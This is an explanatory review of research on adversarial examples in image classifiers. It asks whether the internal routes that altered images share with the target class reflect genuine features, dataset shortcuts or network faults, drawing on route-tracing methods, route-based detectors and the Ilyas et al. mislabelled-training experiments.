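# Do shared internal routes of adversarial examples reveal genuine features or dataset shortcuts?

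## Adversarial examples, internal routes and what "genuine" can mean

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a neural network misclassifies it while a person still sees the original class. The change is called a perturbation. *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) examines a picture of a panda that a classifier labelled a monkey after a perturbation too faint for a person to notice. Here, panda is the source class and monkey is the target class, meaning the wrong class that the network reports after the attack.

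Researchers can trace an adversarial image through the network and identify the internal parts that decide the outcome. These parts are the same for many adversarial images, and near the output they often resemble the parts that decide the outcome for real images of the target class. So a network can label an altered panda image and a real monkey image "monkey" by similar means. The perturbation may have added a real feature of monkeys that people cannot see, or it may only have triggered a correlation that holds in one collection of photographs and has little to do with monkeys. There are other possibilities too, and distinguishing them requires careful use of words such as "feature" and "genuine". Almost all the evidence comes from image classifiers.

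### From pixels to class scores

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels. Each pixel has three numbers, for red, green and blue, usually whole numbers from 0 to 255. CIFAR-10 is a research dataset of 60,000 images in ten classes. Each image is 32 × 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers. ImageNet, the other standard dataset in this literature, is far larger, and its usual version has 1,000 classes.

Most of these studies use a convolutional network, a type of classifier that transforms the numbers in stages called layers. In each layer, a set of small filters slides across the grid. At every position, a filter computes a weighted sum of the numbers beneath it, and the layer then applies a simple non-linear rule, such as setting negative results to zero. The output of one filter is a channel, or feature map, and its values are activations. The next layer takes these channels as its input. Low layers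 respond mostly to edges and textures that many classes share, while high layers respond to patterns specific to particular classes. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019) use this difference to explain some of their results in *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*.

By the last layer the image has become a short list of activations, $h$. For each class $c$ the network holds a matching list of weights, $w_c$, and the class score is a weighted sum:

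$$z_c = \sum_m w_{c,m}\, h_m$$

The class with the highest score is the prediction. ResNet-18, a common ImageNet classifier, computes 1,000 scores from only 512 activations. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) makes this compression central to its explanation of adversarial examples. Because this last step is a sum, we can read off how much each channel added to the score for "monkey". The effect of earlier layers passes through many sums and non-linear functions, so it can't be read off directly, which is why tracing methods exist.

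### How an attack finds its perturbation

The loss is a number that is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. Training computes how the loss changes with each weight and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. An attack keeps the weights fixed, computes how the loss changes with each number in the image, and adjusts the image to increase the loss. The list of these rates of change is called the gradient.

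The standard attack is projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed as close to the strongest attack that relies on gradients alone. It repeats one update:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\left( x^{(t)} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left( \nabla_x L(x^{(t)}, y) \right) \right)$$

Here $x^{(t)}$ is the image after $t$ steps, $y$ its true label, $L$ the loss and $\alpha$ the step size. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, so every number with a non-zero slope moves up or down by the same amount. The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ then moves any number that is more than ε from its value in the original image back to that limit. To steer the image towards a chosen class, the attacker replaces $y$ with that class and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

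Common settings are ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, with ten steps. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) use them to attack images during training in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. The settings are fractions because pixel values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. On the 0 to 255 scale, each step moves a value by 2 levels, and the value can end at most 8 levels from where it began. Suppose a red value began at 120, has reached 127 after several steps, and has a positive slope. The next step takes it to 129, but its permitted range is 112 to 128, so the projection sets it to 128. A neighbouring value that began at 64, has reached 61 and has a negative slope moves to 59. This is within its range, so the projection leaves it unchanged.

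Changes this small can matter because there are so many of them. If each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image altered the loss by 0.001 per brightness level, moving every number 2 levels in its harmful direction would raise the loss by about 6, provided the slopes held steady. The probability of the correct class would then fall from near certainty to about 0.2%. Real networks also fail in this way. Zhang and colleagues trained a standard network, VGG-16, that classified 91.1% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Under attack, its accuracy fell to 20.6% at ε = 2/255 and to 0.1% at ε = 8/255.

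The limit ε bounds the size of a change to an image but doesn't guarantee that people will still see the same class. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people images from attacks on their own most robust network and estimated that about 10% no longer fitted their original label. Strictly, those images are not adversarial examples. The human study was small, but it suggests that changes within 8/255 don't always preserve an image's class.

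The main defence is adversarial training, in which the network trains on adversarial examples with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues defined it as finding the weights that minimise the average loss after an attacker has picked the worst permitted perturbation for each image. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, it raised accuracy under attack at ε = 8/255 from 0.1% to 37.2% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 91.1% to 85.1%. Later methods do much better. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the most robust CIFAR-10 model on a public leaderboard at 75.28% under attack and 93.6% on unaltered images, where the best ordinary model reaches 99.5%.

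### Internal routes and what they share

Most of a network's channels contribute little to any one prediction. An internal route is the set of channels, neurons or connections that a tracing method identifies as decisive for that prediction. Methods define this set differently, so a route depends partly on the method used to extract it. *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths* (Wang, Su and colleagues) identifies critical channels in every layer. *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction* (Qiu, Leng and colleagues, 2019) traces an "effective path" of single neurons and the connections between them. Cao and colleagues look for a "datapath", the smallest group of neurons that still yields the same prediction.

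The claim that adversarial examples "share routes" can mean three different things, depending on what they share them with.

Adversarial examples may share internal routes with one another. Zhang and colleagues ran attacks on images, aimed at ten target classes, and compared the channels that each attack disturbed most. These channels were largely the same across targets in the low layers but differed a good deal in the top layers.

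An adversarial example may also share its route with real images of the target class. Wang and colleagues found that altered images followed the target class's typical routes in the high layers. Cao and colleagues describe the same pattern for an altered image of a panda, whose datapath first diverges from that of the unaltered image and later merges with that of a monkey.

Finally, an adversarial image and its original start out along similar routes, as expected of two nearly identical pictures. Some trace of the original can last until the output. Qiu and colleagues observed that the second-ranked class for an adversarial image is often the original image's class.

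The overlap with real target-class images is the most relevant of these to the title question, because it might indicate that the perturbation carried something belonging to the class. Adversarial examples could resemble one another only because they exploit the same weakness, and whatever an altered image shares with its original may come from the original's pixels.

### Features, useful and robust

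Most of this debate relies on a definition of "feature" that is wider than the everyday one, which covers things like a cat's whiskers or tail. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. A measure of how furry a picture looks would qualify, and so would an arbitrary sum of pixel values that means nothing to anyone. For convenience, they rescale each feature to have mean zero and variance one. They consider two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$.

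A feature is useful, to degree $\rho > 0$, if it correlates with the label on average. The average, written $\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}$, runs over pairs of an image $x$ and its label $y$ from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\, y \cdot f(x) \,\Big] \ge \rho$$

It is robustly useful, to degree $\gamma > 0$, if the correlation survives the worst perturbation $\delta$ in the permitted set $\Delta(x)$:

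$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\, \inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta) \,\Big] \ge \gamma$$

If a feature $f$ equals +1 or −1 on ordinary images and matches the label $y$ on 90% of them, its usefulness, the average of $y \cdot f$, is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the worst permitted perturbation lowers $y \cdot f$ by 0.3 on every image, the average is still 0.5 and the feature is robust. If the perturbation can lower it by 1.5, the average falls to −0.7. The feature still predicts the label well on ordinary images, but an attacker can make it indicate the wrong class. Ilyas and colleagues call this a useful, non-robust feature. Robustness depends on which perturbations are permitted, so a feature that is robust at ε = 2/255 may fail at 8/255.

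The ordinary training objective doesn't favor either sort of feature, since anything that correlates with the label lowers the loss. Ilyas and colleagues treat the activations in a deep network's last layer before the class scores as the features it uses. The channels at the end of a route are therefore features in this sense, and one could measure how useful and how robust each of them is.

### Shortcuts

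Neither formula covers what happens outside $\mathcal{D}$. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) addresses this by sorting the rules a network might learn according to which data they work on. Some rules fail even on the training images. Others work on the training images but fail on new images from the same source, which is overfitting. A shortcut works on both sets of images but fails on data that differ systematically from the training data. An intended rule works on all three.

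Their toy case is a network that learns to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network scored well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than chance when the layout changed, because it had learned location instead of shape. In their more worrying medical case, a classifier appeared to detect pneumonia in X-rays but had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible in the scan, and relied on pneumonia being more common at some hospitals than others.

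Geirhos and colleagues admit that which solution counts as intended is "in the eye of the beholder". For the question of shared routes, it is enough to call a feature genuine if it still predicts the label outside the dataset or training task in which the network learned it, whether or not a person would think of using it. Testing for a shortcut therefore means changing the dataset and leaving the images unperturbed, whereas testing for robustness means perturbing images from the same dataset. Four features that a network might learn from photographs of cows show how a feature can pass either test and fail the other.

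| | Genuine (still predicts "cow" elsewhere) | Shortcut (predicts "cow" only in this dataset or task) |
|---|---|---|
| **Robust** (small perturbations cannot reverse it) | The outline of the animal | The grass it stands on |
| **Non-robust** (small perturbations can reverse it) | The fine grain of its coat, where this amounts to a few brightness levels | A faint trace of the one camera that took all the cow pictures |

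Geirhos and colleagues cite real cases of the grass example, in which classifiers failed on cows at the beach. Grass is a robust feature, because a change of eight brightness levels will not turn a meadow into sand, but it is still a shortcut. The camera trace has a laboratory counterpart in "unlearnable examples", training images to which researchers add faint noise tied to the label. Networks trained on them do very badly on clean test images, and *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) reports the view that the noise acts as a kind of shortcut. The coat is only an illustration, and how much networks rely on features like it is a large part of the dispute.

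An attacker limited to 8/255 can barely change outlines or meadows, so any predictive features the perturbation alters will mostly belong in the bottom row. Which column they belong in is an open question. The literature sometimes conflates the two distinctions. Geirhos and colleagues regard adversarial examples as at least partly a consequence of shortcut learning, because perturbations modify highly predictive patterns. Ilyas and colleagues treat such patterns as legitimate features for the same reason, their high predictive power.

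### Four candidate answers

The answers on offer can be true together. Ilyas and colleagues state that their findings do not rule out other causes, and Stevinson and colleagues present theirs as sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, not necessary. In brief, the shared routes might reveal any of the following:

- Real properties of the data, which people overlook but which predict the class, and which the perturbation adds or removes.
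- Shortcuts, which predict the class in one dataset or training task and fail outside it.
- Faults of one trained network, which Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, call adversarial bugs and which an attack can exploit without changing any predictive feature of the data.
- Interference inside the network, which arises because it packs more internal features into a layer than the layer has dimensions (an arrangement called superposition), so that a push on one of them spills over into others.

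## What tracing adversarial images through a network has found

Two tracing methods shaped later work on the routes of adversarial images. Wang and colleagues introduced the first in 2018, and Qiu and colleagues introduced a faster one that is easier to interpret in 2019. Wang's group found that altered images end up on the usual routes of the target class, while Qiu's group found that they stray from those routes. These findings seem to conflict partly because the two methods define a route differently.

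### Gates on channels

Wang and colleagues attach a gate to every channel of a trained network. The gate is a single number, λ, that multiplies the channel's output. At 1 the channel passes unchanged, and at 0 it is off. The network's own weights stay fixed. Taking one image at a time, the method searches for gates that are mostly zero but still reproduce the network's original answer, by minimising

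$$\mathcal{L}\big(f(x),\, f(x;\Lambda)\big) + \gamma \sum_k \lVert \lambda_k \rVert_1, \qquad \lambda_k \ge 0$$

Here $f(x)$ is the full network's list of class probabilities, $f(x;\Lambda)$ is the list from the gated network, and $\lambda_k$ holds the gates of layer $k$. The first term, the cross-entropy $-\sum_i p_i \log q_i$, is smallest when the gated network's probabilities $q$ match the full network's probabilities $p$. The second term is a sparsity penalty equal to the sum of all the gates multiplied by γ = 0.05, so every open gate increases the penalty. Gates cannot be negative, because a negative gate would reverse a channel's effect instead of weakening it.

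All gates start at 1. The method then takes 30 steps of gradient descent, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a momentum of 0.9, so each step carries over nine-tenths of the one before. The penalty pushes every gate down at the same pace. If a channel makes no difference to the output, its gate takes 29 steps to fall to 0, so 30 steps are only just enough. If a channel matters, its gate stays open, because closing it would raise the first term. Among the gate settings reached that leave the top-ranked class unchanged, the method keeps the one with the lowest loss. The channels whose gates are still above zero form the route, which Wang and colleagues call the critical data routing path.

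The gates reproduce the network's prediction whether or not it matches the true label, so the method also works on adversarial images. If the network labels a panda "monkey", the method finds channels that are enough to produce the label "monkey".

Across ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, the average route through VGG-16 contained 13.5% of the network's roughly 4,000 channels. Two simpler procedures, which remove the channels with the smallest weights or the weakest activations until the prediction changes, had to keep about 89%. Wang and colleagues then switched off, in the full network, the 1% of each route's channels that had the largest gates. That is only five or six channels, but accuracy fell by 33.84 points, from 70.79% to about 37%. Switching off the whole route brought accuracy close to zero. The network needs these channels, but that alone doesn't establish that the gated network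 reaches its answer in the same way as the full one.

### Working back from the predicted class

The gate method is slow because it runs a small optimisation for every image. It took 106 seconds per image on AlexNet, an older ImageNet classifier. Qiu and colleagues cut this to 1.4 seconds by skipping the optimisation and finding the route from the sums the network already computes.

Their method starts in the last layer, at the neuron of the predicted class, whose value is a weighted sum of activations. It keeps the smallest set of weights whose products with those activations supply at least a share θ of the sum. Suppose that θ = 0.5 and the class neuron has four inputs:

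| Input neuron | Activation | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| B | 3.0 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| C | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| D | 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.4 |

The products add up to 5.0, so the chosen connections must supply at least 2.5. A alone supplies only 2.4, but A and B together supply 4.2, so the method keeps those two connections and drops the other two. It then applies the same rule to A and to B, combines the connections selected for each, and continues layer by layer to the input to produce the effective path. A connection with a negative product, like D's, never enters the path, so the path records only what raised the score.

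The effective path method treats each position in each channel of a convolutional layer as a separate neuron, so an effective path can show whether a channel is active in the centre of the picture or in a corner. The gate method can't, because it uses a single gate for all positions in a channel.

A class has a route too. Qiu and colleagues build it by merging the routes of all the training images of that class that the network classified correctly. They then measure how much of an image's own route lies inside the route of its predicted class:

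$$J = \frac{|S \cap \tilde{S}_p|}{|S|}$$

Here $S$ is the set of connections in the image's route and $\tilde{S}_p$ is the set for the predicted class $p$. If the image's route has 1,000 connections and 940 of them appear in the class route, the overlap is 0.94. A connection enters the class route if even one correctly classified training image of that class relied on it, so its presence there is weak evidence that it is typical. Its absence is more informative, because it means no such image relied on it.

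Classes that look alike share more of their routes. In LeNet, a small network for handwritten digits, the routes of two different digits have on average about half of their combined connections in common. The overlap is 60% for 5 and 8, which have similar shapes, and averages about 35% for 1, which resembles the other digits least. Similarly, in CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs with 100 classes, two kinds of flower share more of their routes than a flower and a vehicle do.

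### Towards the target class

Wang and colleagues altered an image with ten small gradient steps, extracted gates for the altered image, the original and 50 real images of the target class, and correlated the gates layer by layer. In one case, the attack changed the network's classification from "tabby cat" to "car wheel". In the low layers, the altered image's gates resembled those of the original. With depth, they became less like the original's and more like those of real car wheels. The gates shifted in the same way in an untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong class and in this case ended at "borzoi", a breed of dog.

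A third attack made the network classify a tabby cat as a "tiger cat", and the altered image's route hardly diverged from the original's. The two classes already share much of their routes. When the source and target classes are alike, an altered image will share a route with the target class whether or not the perturbation added anything that belongs to that class. The car wheel attack is better evidence, since a cat and a wheel have little in common. But three cases are too few to establish how common the pattern is.

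Cao and colleagues tried to count it, building on a 2018 paper of the same title, by largely the same team, that studied single images closely. In the earlier paper, Mengchen Liu, Shixia Liu and colleagues used an attack that had won a competition the year before. It cut the accuracy of ResNet-101, a 101-layer classifier, from 96.3% to 0.9% on 1,000 images. An expert from the winning team compared eleven panda pictures with their altered versions, all of which the network labelled as guenon monkeys. Along the datapaths, the activations of the two sets were almost identical in the lower layers, but their similarity dropped sharply at one layer and was near zero by the end. A channel in that layer that responds to black patches resembling a panda's ear was active for the unaltered pandas but not for the altered ones.

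This explained why the network no longer classified the picture as a panda, but not why it classified it as a monkey. Of the channels in the datapath of real monkeys, the one that the altered panda activated most strongly responds to monkey faces. It was active at the top right corner of the picture, where a dark strip runs between two brighter ones, like a guenon's nose between its cheeks. In the 2020 extension, Cao and colleagues noted that the unaltered picture contains the same strips but doesn't activate such a channel. They traced the activation further down the network to a channel that responds to animals' eyes, which the perturbation had activated at a small spot in the same corner. The expert's interpretation was that a faint eye had been added to the existing nose and cheeks, and that together they passed for a face. This is one person's interpretation of one picture, but if it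 is right, the perturbation added an actual piece of monkey to the panda, which would be sharing with the target class in a strong sense.

The merging doesn't always happen. Liu and colleagues gave the same altered panda to VGG-16, a network that the attack had no access to. VGG-16 labelled it "beagle" with a probability of only 0.46, while real beagles scored between 0.75 and 1.0. A second expert from the winning team found no clear point where the altered panda's datapath joined the beagles', and attributed this to the low score. The datapaths did share a channel that responds to a beagle's black nose, and the panda's black ear had activated it.

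Cao and colleagues had difficulty measuring how often routes diverge and then merge, because several channels in a network may do nearly the same job, which can give an image more than one equally good datapath. They found two such datapaths for a single picture of a deer, each with a different channel for the deer's head. Two images could therefore seem to differ only because the extraction picked different duplicate channels. To address this, they added a penalty on the distance between the datapaths being compared. The penalty makes real sharing easier to find, but it also biases the method toward finding sharing.

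They then applied a strict test. In each of the last eight layers, the altered image had to move closer to the target image relative to the source image, and its advantage had to be greatest in the last layer. For every altered image, they sampled 20 real images of the target class and tested the one with the most similar datapath. Across 100 classes, only 4.2% of these pairs passed, or 1.1% with routes from the gate method. If each layer's step were a coin toss, all eight would go in the right direction once in 256 tries, or 0.4% of the time, so the pattern is probably more than luck. But most altered images don't move toward the target as steadily as in the panda-to-monkey example.

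Single channels are easier to interpret than whole routes. In *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019) matched channels of ResNet-152 to concepts, using images in which people had marked the pixels belonging to each colour, texture, object part or object. A channel counts as a lamp detector if the regions where it is most active overlap enough with the regions marked as lamps. One attack changed the network's label for an image from "table lamp" to "studio couch". In the deepest layers, a lamp channel weakened and a sofa channel strengthened. When another image's label changed from "airliner" to "seashore", an airplane channel weakened and a beach channel strengthened, while a low-layer channel for blue stayed active, as one would expect since sky and sea are both blue.

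These results cover only the individual channels that adversarial images share with the target class, not the connections between channels. Xu and colleagues also showed that an attack needs less distortion when it both suppresses the source class and promotes the target class. They took an attack that made a network classify a flatworm as a "knot" and confined its perturbation to the region that mattered most for "flatworm". The attack still worked, but its largest local distortion rose from 0.25 to 1.2 because it could no longer promote "knot" elsewhere in the image.

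### Off the usual route

By contrast, Qiu and colleagues measured how much of an image's effective path lies inside the route of its predicted class. On LeNet, the overlap was almost always 1 for ordinary test digits and mostly lower for adversarial ones. On AlexNet, altered photographs also had lower overlaps than ordinary ones, and the gap was widest in the middle of the network, where the convolutional layers end and the fully connected layers begin. On ResNet-50, it was widest in the last several layers. When a network labels an altered panda photograph "monkey", it therefore relies partly on connections that weren't in the effective path of any correctly classified training image of a monkey.

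They also traced routes from the class that the network ranked second. For these routes, altered images had higher overlaps than ordinary ones, the reverse of the earlier result. The second-ranked class for an altered image is often the original image's true class, so much of the original's route is still in use even though the network's answer has changed. Of these studies, only this one directly measured how the route of the original class survives to the output.

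Both groups used their findings to build detectors that flag an image as adversarial by its route. Wang and colleagues trained standard classifiers on the gates. Qiu and colleagues used a simpler score. They gave each layer-by-layer overlap a fitted weight, then added the weighted overlaps for the first-ranked class and subtracted those for the second-ranked class. A low score marks an image as suspicious.

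Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Anomaly Detection Based on Critical Paths for Deep Neural Networks*, retested the effective-path detector and proposed a new one. Their detector uses critical paths, which have one neuron per layer. The method starts with a random path and repeatedly swaps one neuron for another in the same layer, keeping the swap if the path then catches more anomalies. For each class, 21 paths vote on whether an image is normal.

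Researchers usually measure such detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly picked adversarial image as more suspicious than a randomly picked ordinary one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1.

| Detector | Network and images | Attacks | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates, Wang and colleagues | VGG-16, ImageNet | Targeted | 0.88–0.92 |
| Effective paths, Qiu and colleagues | LeNet, digits | Untargeted | 0.92–0.95 |
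| Effective paths, Qiu and colleagues | AlexNet and ResNet-50, ImageNet | Untargeted | 0.82–0.89 |
| Effective paths, Qiu and colleagues | AlexNet, ImageNet | Targeted | 0.94 |
| Effective paths, retest by Zhao and colleagues | LeNet, digits | Five kinds | 0.84–0.98 |
| Effective paths, retest by Zhao and colleagues | ResNet-44, CIFAR-10 | Five kinds | 0.73–0.96 |
| Critical paths, Zhao and colleagues | ResNet-44, CIFAR-10 | Five kinds | 0.98–1.00 |

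Every detector here, including the one built on gates, depends on a difference between adversarial and real images. If the gates of an altered image matched those of real car wheels at every layer, no classifier could tell them apart. The gate detector works because the altered image combines the low-layer gates of a cat with the high-layer gates of a wheel. Wang and colleagues left untargeted attacks out of their test because such attacks mostly end in a class close to the original, where the two halves of the route differ too little.

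Unlike the older routes, the 2025 chains are made of neurons that Zhao and colleagues selected for exposing anomalies, which a neuron can do without influencing the predicted class. Their scores therefore show that altered images differ from real images of the predicted class at these neurons, but not which neurons produced the label. Zhao and colleagues also drew one-neuron-per-layer chains at random from the effective paths and scored them in the same way. On ResNet-44 these chains still reached AUCs of 0.85 to 1.00. The anomalies in an altered image seem to be spread widely along its route, so that a detector can find them without a careful search.

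Unusual inputs in general, not just adversarial images, leave the usual route of a class. The effective-path detector also caught 93.85% of randomly generated images on LeNet, and the 2025 detector flags noise and photographs from unrelated datasets. A low overlap with the usual route is therefore weak evidence about what a perturbation contains, since pure static can produce one too.

### How both findings can hold

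Wang and colleagues ask whether the altered image has moved from the source class towards the target class, while Qiu and colleagues ask whether it looks like an ordinary member of the target class. Suppose, with invented figures, that in some high layer the gates of two real monkey images correlate at 0.7, and those of an unaltered panda and a monkey at 0.2. If an altered panda's gates correlate with a monkey's at 0.5, it has moved more than half of the way towards the monkey class. But its gates are still less like a monkey's than two monkeys' gates are like each other, and a detector can use that difference.

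It also matters whether a method tracks whole channels or individual connections. In the altered panda, the channel for monkey faces was active in the top right corner. A gate would show that the altered panda and real monkeys use the same channel. An effective path would also record the position, and if no training monkey had its face in that corner, the connections would count as foreign to the class. Two images can therefore share a channel but differ in almost everything that feeds it. This explanation follows from how the methods define a route, but none of the studies tested it by running both methods on the same images at both levels.

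*Understanding the Role of Pathways in a Deep Neural Network*, by Lyu, Pang and Wang (2024), follows each pixel forwards through VGG-16 and records which channels receive its strongest pathways. Each image's record has 5,696 entries, one for each channel across 18 layers, giving the share of the image that leads mainly to that channel. In one example, an adversarial image of a deer that the network came to label "airplane", the pathways gradually diverged from those of the original image and approached those of a real airplane.

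Lyu and colleagues then took 400 groups, each with an original CIFAR-10 image, its altered version and a target image, which was a real image of the class the network assigned to the altered version. They measured the straight-line distance between the full records. The altered images were farther from the target images than the originals were. So an altered deer image can move closer to an airplane image in its main pathways and still be farther from it overall than the original deer image was.

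An altered image can move in the target's direction and still end up farther from the target. If the original is at (0, 0), the target at (3, 0) and the altered image at (1, 4), the altered image has moved one unit in the target's direction and four units sideways, and its distance from the target has grown from 3 to about 4.5. A perturbation that adds a little of the target class and a lot of unrelated disturbance would produce this arrangement.

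The result goes further than that of Qiu and colleagues, who found only that altered images are less typical of the target class than its real members, but it rests on a less direct measure. The distance covers all layers, including the low ones where nobody expects a match with the target class, and each comparison uses a single target image. The method also adds 1 to every filter weight. Most trained weights are much smaller than 1 in magnitude, so the pathways probably reflect which channels and positions are active more than how strongly they connect.

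On balance, altered images follow the target class's route only in part. In the high layers, the wrong answer often comes from channels that real members of the target class also use. But the support those channels receive from lower layers and from particular places in the image is often abnormal. Any account of what the perturbation carries has to explain both findings.

### What attacks have in common

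A separate question is whether adversarial images share routes with one another. Qiu and colleagues compared attacks that work very differently, some changing every pixel slightly and others changing a few pixels a lot. On AlexNet, all of them lowered the overlap with the predicted class in almost the same pattern from layer to layer. This doesn't show that the attacks used the same connections, because two attacks could each lower the overlap by a tenth in the same layer through entirely different connections.

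Because the profiles are similar, the effective-path detector did well even on attack types it had not been trained on. Qiu and colleagues showed this by adding attack types to the training data one at a time and testing on all types after each addition. A simple detector built on gates did worse, and its accuracy on targeted attacks jumped only once its training data included them. This is probably because it has many more inputs. The effective-path detector uses two overlaps per layer, while the gates of AlexNet come to 1,152 separate numbers, which makes it much easier to overfit to one attack.

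The 2025 retest suggests that the common pattern is less universal than it looked. Zhao and colleagues set the effective-path detector so that it wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary images. On ResNet-44, it then caught about 80% of the images from an attack that changes only a few pixels, but 8% of those from the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack that changes every pixel by the same amount. Their own detector also depended on the attacks used to select its chains. When they used only the fast gradient sign method, its AUC against the standard Carlini-Wagner attack fell from 0.98 to 0.85.

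Zhang and colleagues compared the channels themselves, calling a channel sensitive if its output changes a lot, on average, between an image and its altered version. Attacks aimed at ten different classes disturb largely the same channels in the low layers and different ones near the output. In the last layer before the class scores, they ranked channels once by sensitivity and once by how much each added to the target class's score. On CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between the two lists averaged 0.43, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Overlap among the most disturbed channels is therefore only partial evidence that attacks share the channels that decide the outcome.

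In *Understanding adversarial robustness via critical attacking route*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2021) added influence to the definition of a route by selecting the neurons that contribute most to the decision, which they found layer by layer from gradients. Restraining these neurons made the network more robust, and images that stimulated them more strongly were easier to turn into adversarial examples. A critical attacking route describes where a perturbation gains strength, but by itself it measures none of the three kinds of sharing, because it involves no comparison with other attacks, the target class or the original image.

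Zhang and colleagues took the 10% of channels in VGG-16 that attacks disturbed most and scaled down their outputs by the same factor. At 95% of normal strength, accuracy on unaltered images barely fell and resistance to attack improved slightly. At about 70%, accuracy on unaltered images collapsed, while scaling down an equal number of other channels to the same level did little harm. The network therefore depends on the channels that attacks disturb most to classify ordinary images. Qiu and colleagues describe attacks as working through a "normally inactive path". That may be right for single connections, but many of the channels on the path are among the most active in the network.

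## The case that the routes carry real features of the data

Attacks disturb many of the channels that a network relies on for ordinary images, possibly because they add what those channels normally detect. Ilyas and colleagues argue for something close to this, though they traced no routes. Since training rewards any signal that predicts the label, a network also learns signals so faint that an attacker can add or remove them within ε. An attack towards "monkey" then adds patterns that are more common in pictures of monkeys, including pictures the network has never seen. On this view, an altered picture of a panda shares a route with real pictures of monkeys because the network uses the same detector for those patterns in both.

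*Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), a set of replies to critics in the online journal *Distill*, contrasts this with the possibility that a network puts a large weight on some function of the image that happened to fit the training images but predicts nothing in new ones. An attacker could then change the label by pushing that function up or down, without adding anything that belongs to the target class. The altered image might still activate the target class's channels near the output, since those channels help produce the label either way. A shared route is therefore compatible with both possibilities, and telling them apart takes a different kind of experiment.

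### Learning from mislabelled images

The central experiment of Ilyas and colleagues tests whether perturbations alone can teach a new network to recognise real images. On CIFAR-10 it runs as follows:

1. Train a ResNet-50 classifier on the training images in the ordinary way.
2. Choose a target class for each training image.
3. Attack the image with 100 steps of projected gradient descent, until the classifier assigns it to the target class.
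4. Label the altered image with the target class.
5. Train a new network from scratch on these altered images alone.
6. Test the new network on unaltered test images with their true labels.

In this experiment, ε limits the perturbation's length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) to 0.5. A perturbation of that length spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image would change each by about 0.009 on the scale from 0 to 1, or 2.3 brightness levels.

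To a person, the new training set looks mislabeled. For example, it contains a frog labeled "horse" with no visible trace of a horse. If the perturbations exploited only quirks of the first network, the new network should learn nothing about real horses and get about 10% of the test images right, as it would by guessing.

### Random and fixed targets

Ilyas and colleagues ran the experiment in two versions. In the first, they drew each target at random from all the classes. In the second, the target was always the next class on the list, so every frog was given the target "horse" and every horse the target "ship".

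With random targets, an image's original content is unrelated to its new label. A frog's outline is equally likely to appear under any of the ten labels, so the new network can learn only from the perturbation. The weakness of this version is that a perturbation can also add a little of a robust feature. Engstrom and colleagues give the example of a feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, which an attack can shift by at most 0.1. With random labels, the images labelled "cat" are half cats and half dogs, so the feature averages 0 among them. The attack raises that average to 0.1 and lowers the average among images labelled "dog" to −0.1. The feature is robust because no permitted attack can reverse it, but it now faintly predicts the new labels, and a new network could learn from it.

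Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much robust features could contribute. He took ten robust features from a simple linear classifier, trained a new linear classifier on those features alone, and tested it on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. With random targets, it reached 23.5% accuracy, so robust features can explain some of the success of the random-target version of the experiment. Goh regards the figure as a weak lower bound because more complex robust features might leak more.

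Fixed targets remove this problem. Every dog is now labeled "cat", for instance, and the feature in the example is −0.9 for all of them. A network that learned to associate −0.9 with "cat" would fit its training images perfectly and then get real cats and dogs wrong. As expected, Goh's linear classifier scored 6.81% with fixed targets, which is worse than guessing.

The version with random targets therefore tests whether perturbations contain anything a network can learn from. With fixed targets, the test is whether a network will learn from these faint patterns even when the visible content of the image offers an easier rule that leads to the wrong answer.

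### The results and their replication

Three groups have built both kinds of training set. Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026, and Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, needed both sets for their own experiment. The table gives accuracy on unaltered test images. Restricted ImageNet sorts part of ImageNet into nine broad classes such as dog, bird and fish. Springer's group used smaller versions of such images and a smaller network.

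| Study | Images | Ordinary training | Random targets | Fixed targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 95.3% | 63.3% | 43.7% |
| Crawford and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 94.1% | 62.0% | 33.4% |
| Springer and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 94.1% | 46.8% | 21.9% |
| Ilyas and colleagues | Restricted ImageNet | 96.6% | 87.9% | 64.4% |
| Springer and colleagues | Nine ImageNet classes, 64 × 64 pixels | 94.8% | 49.2% | 38.3% |

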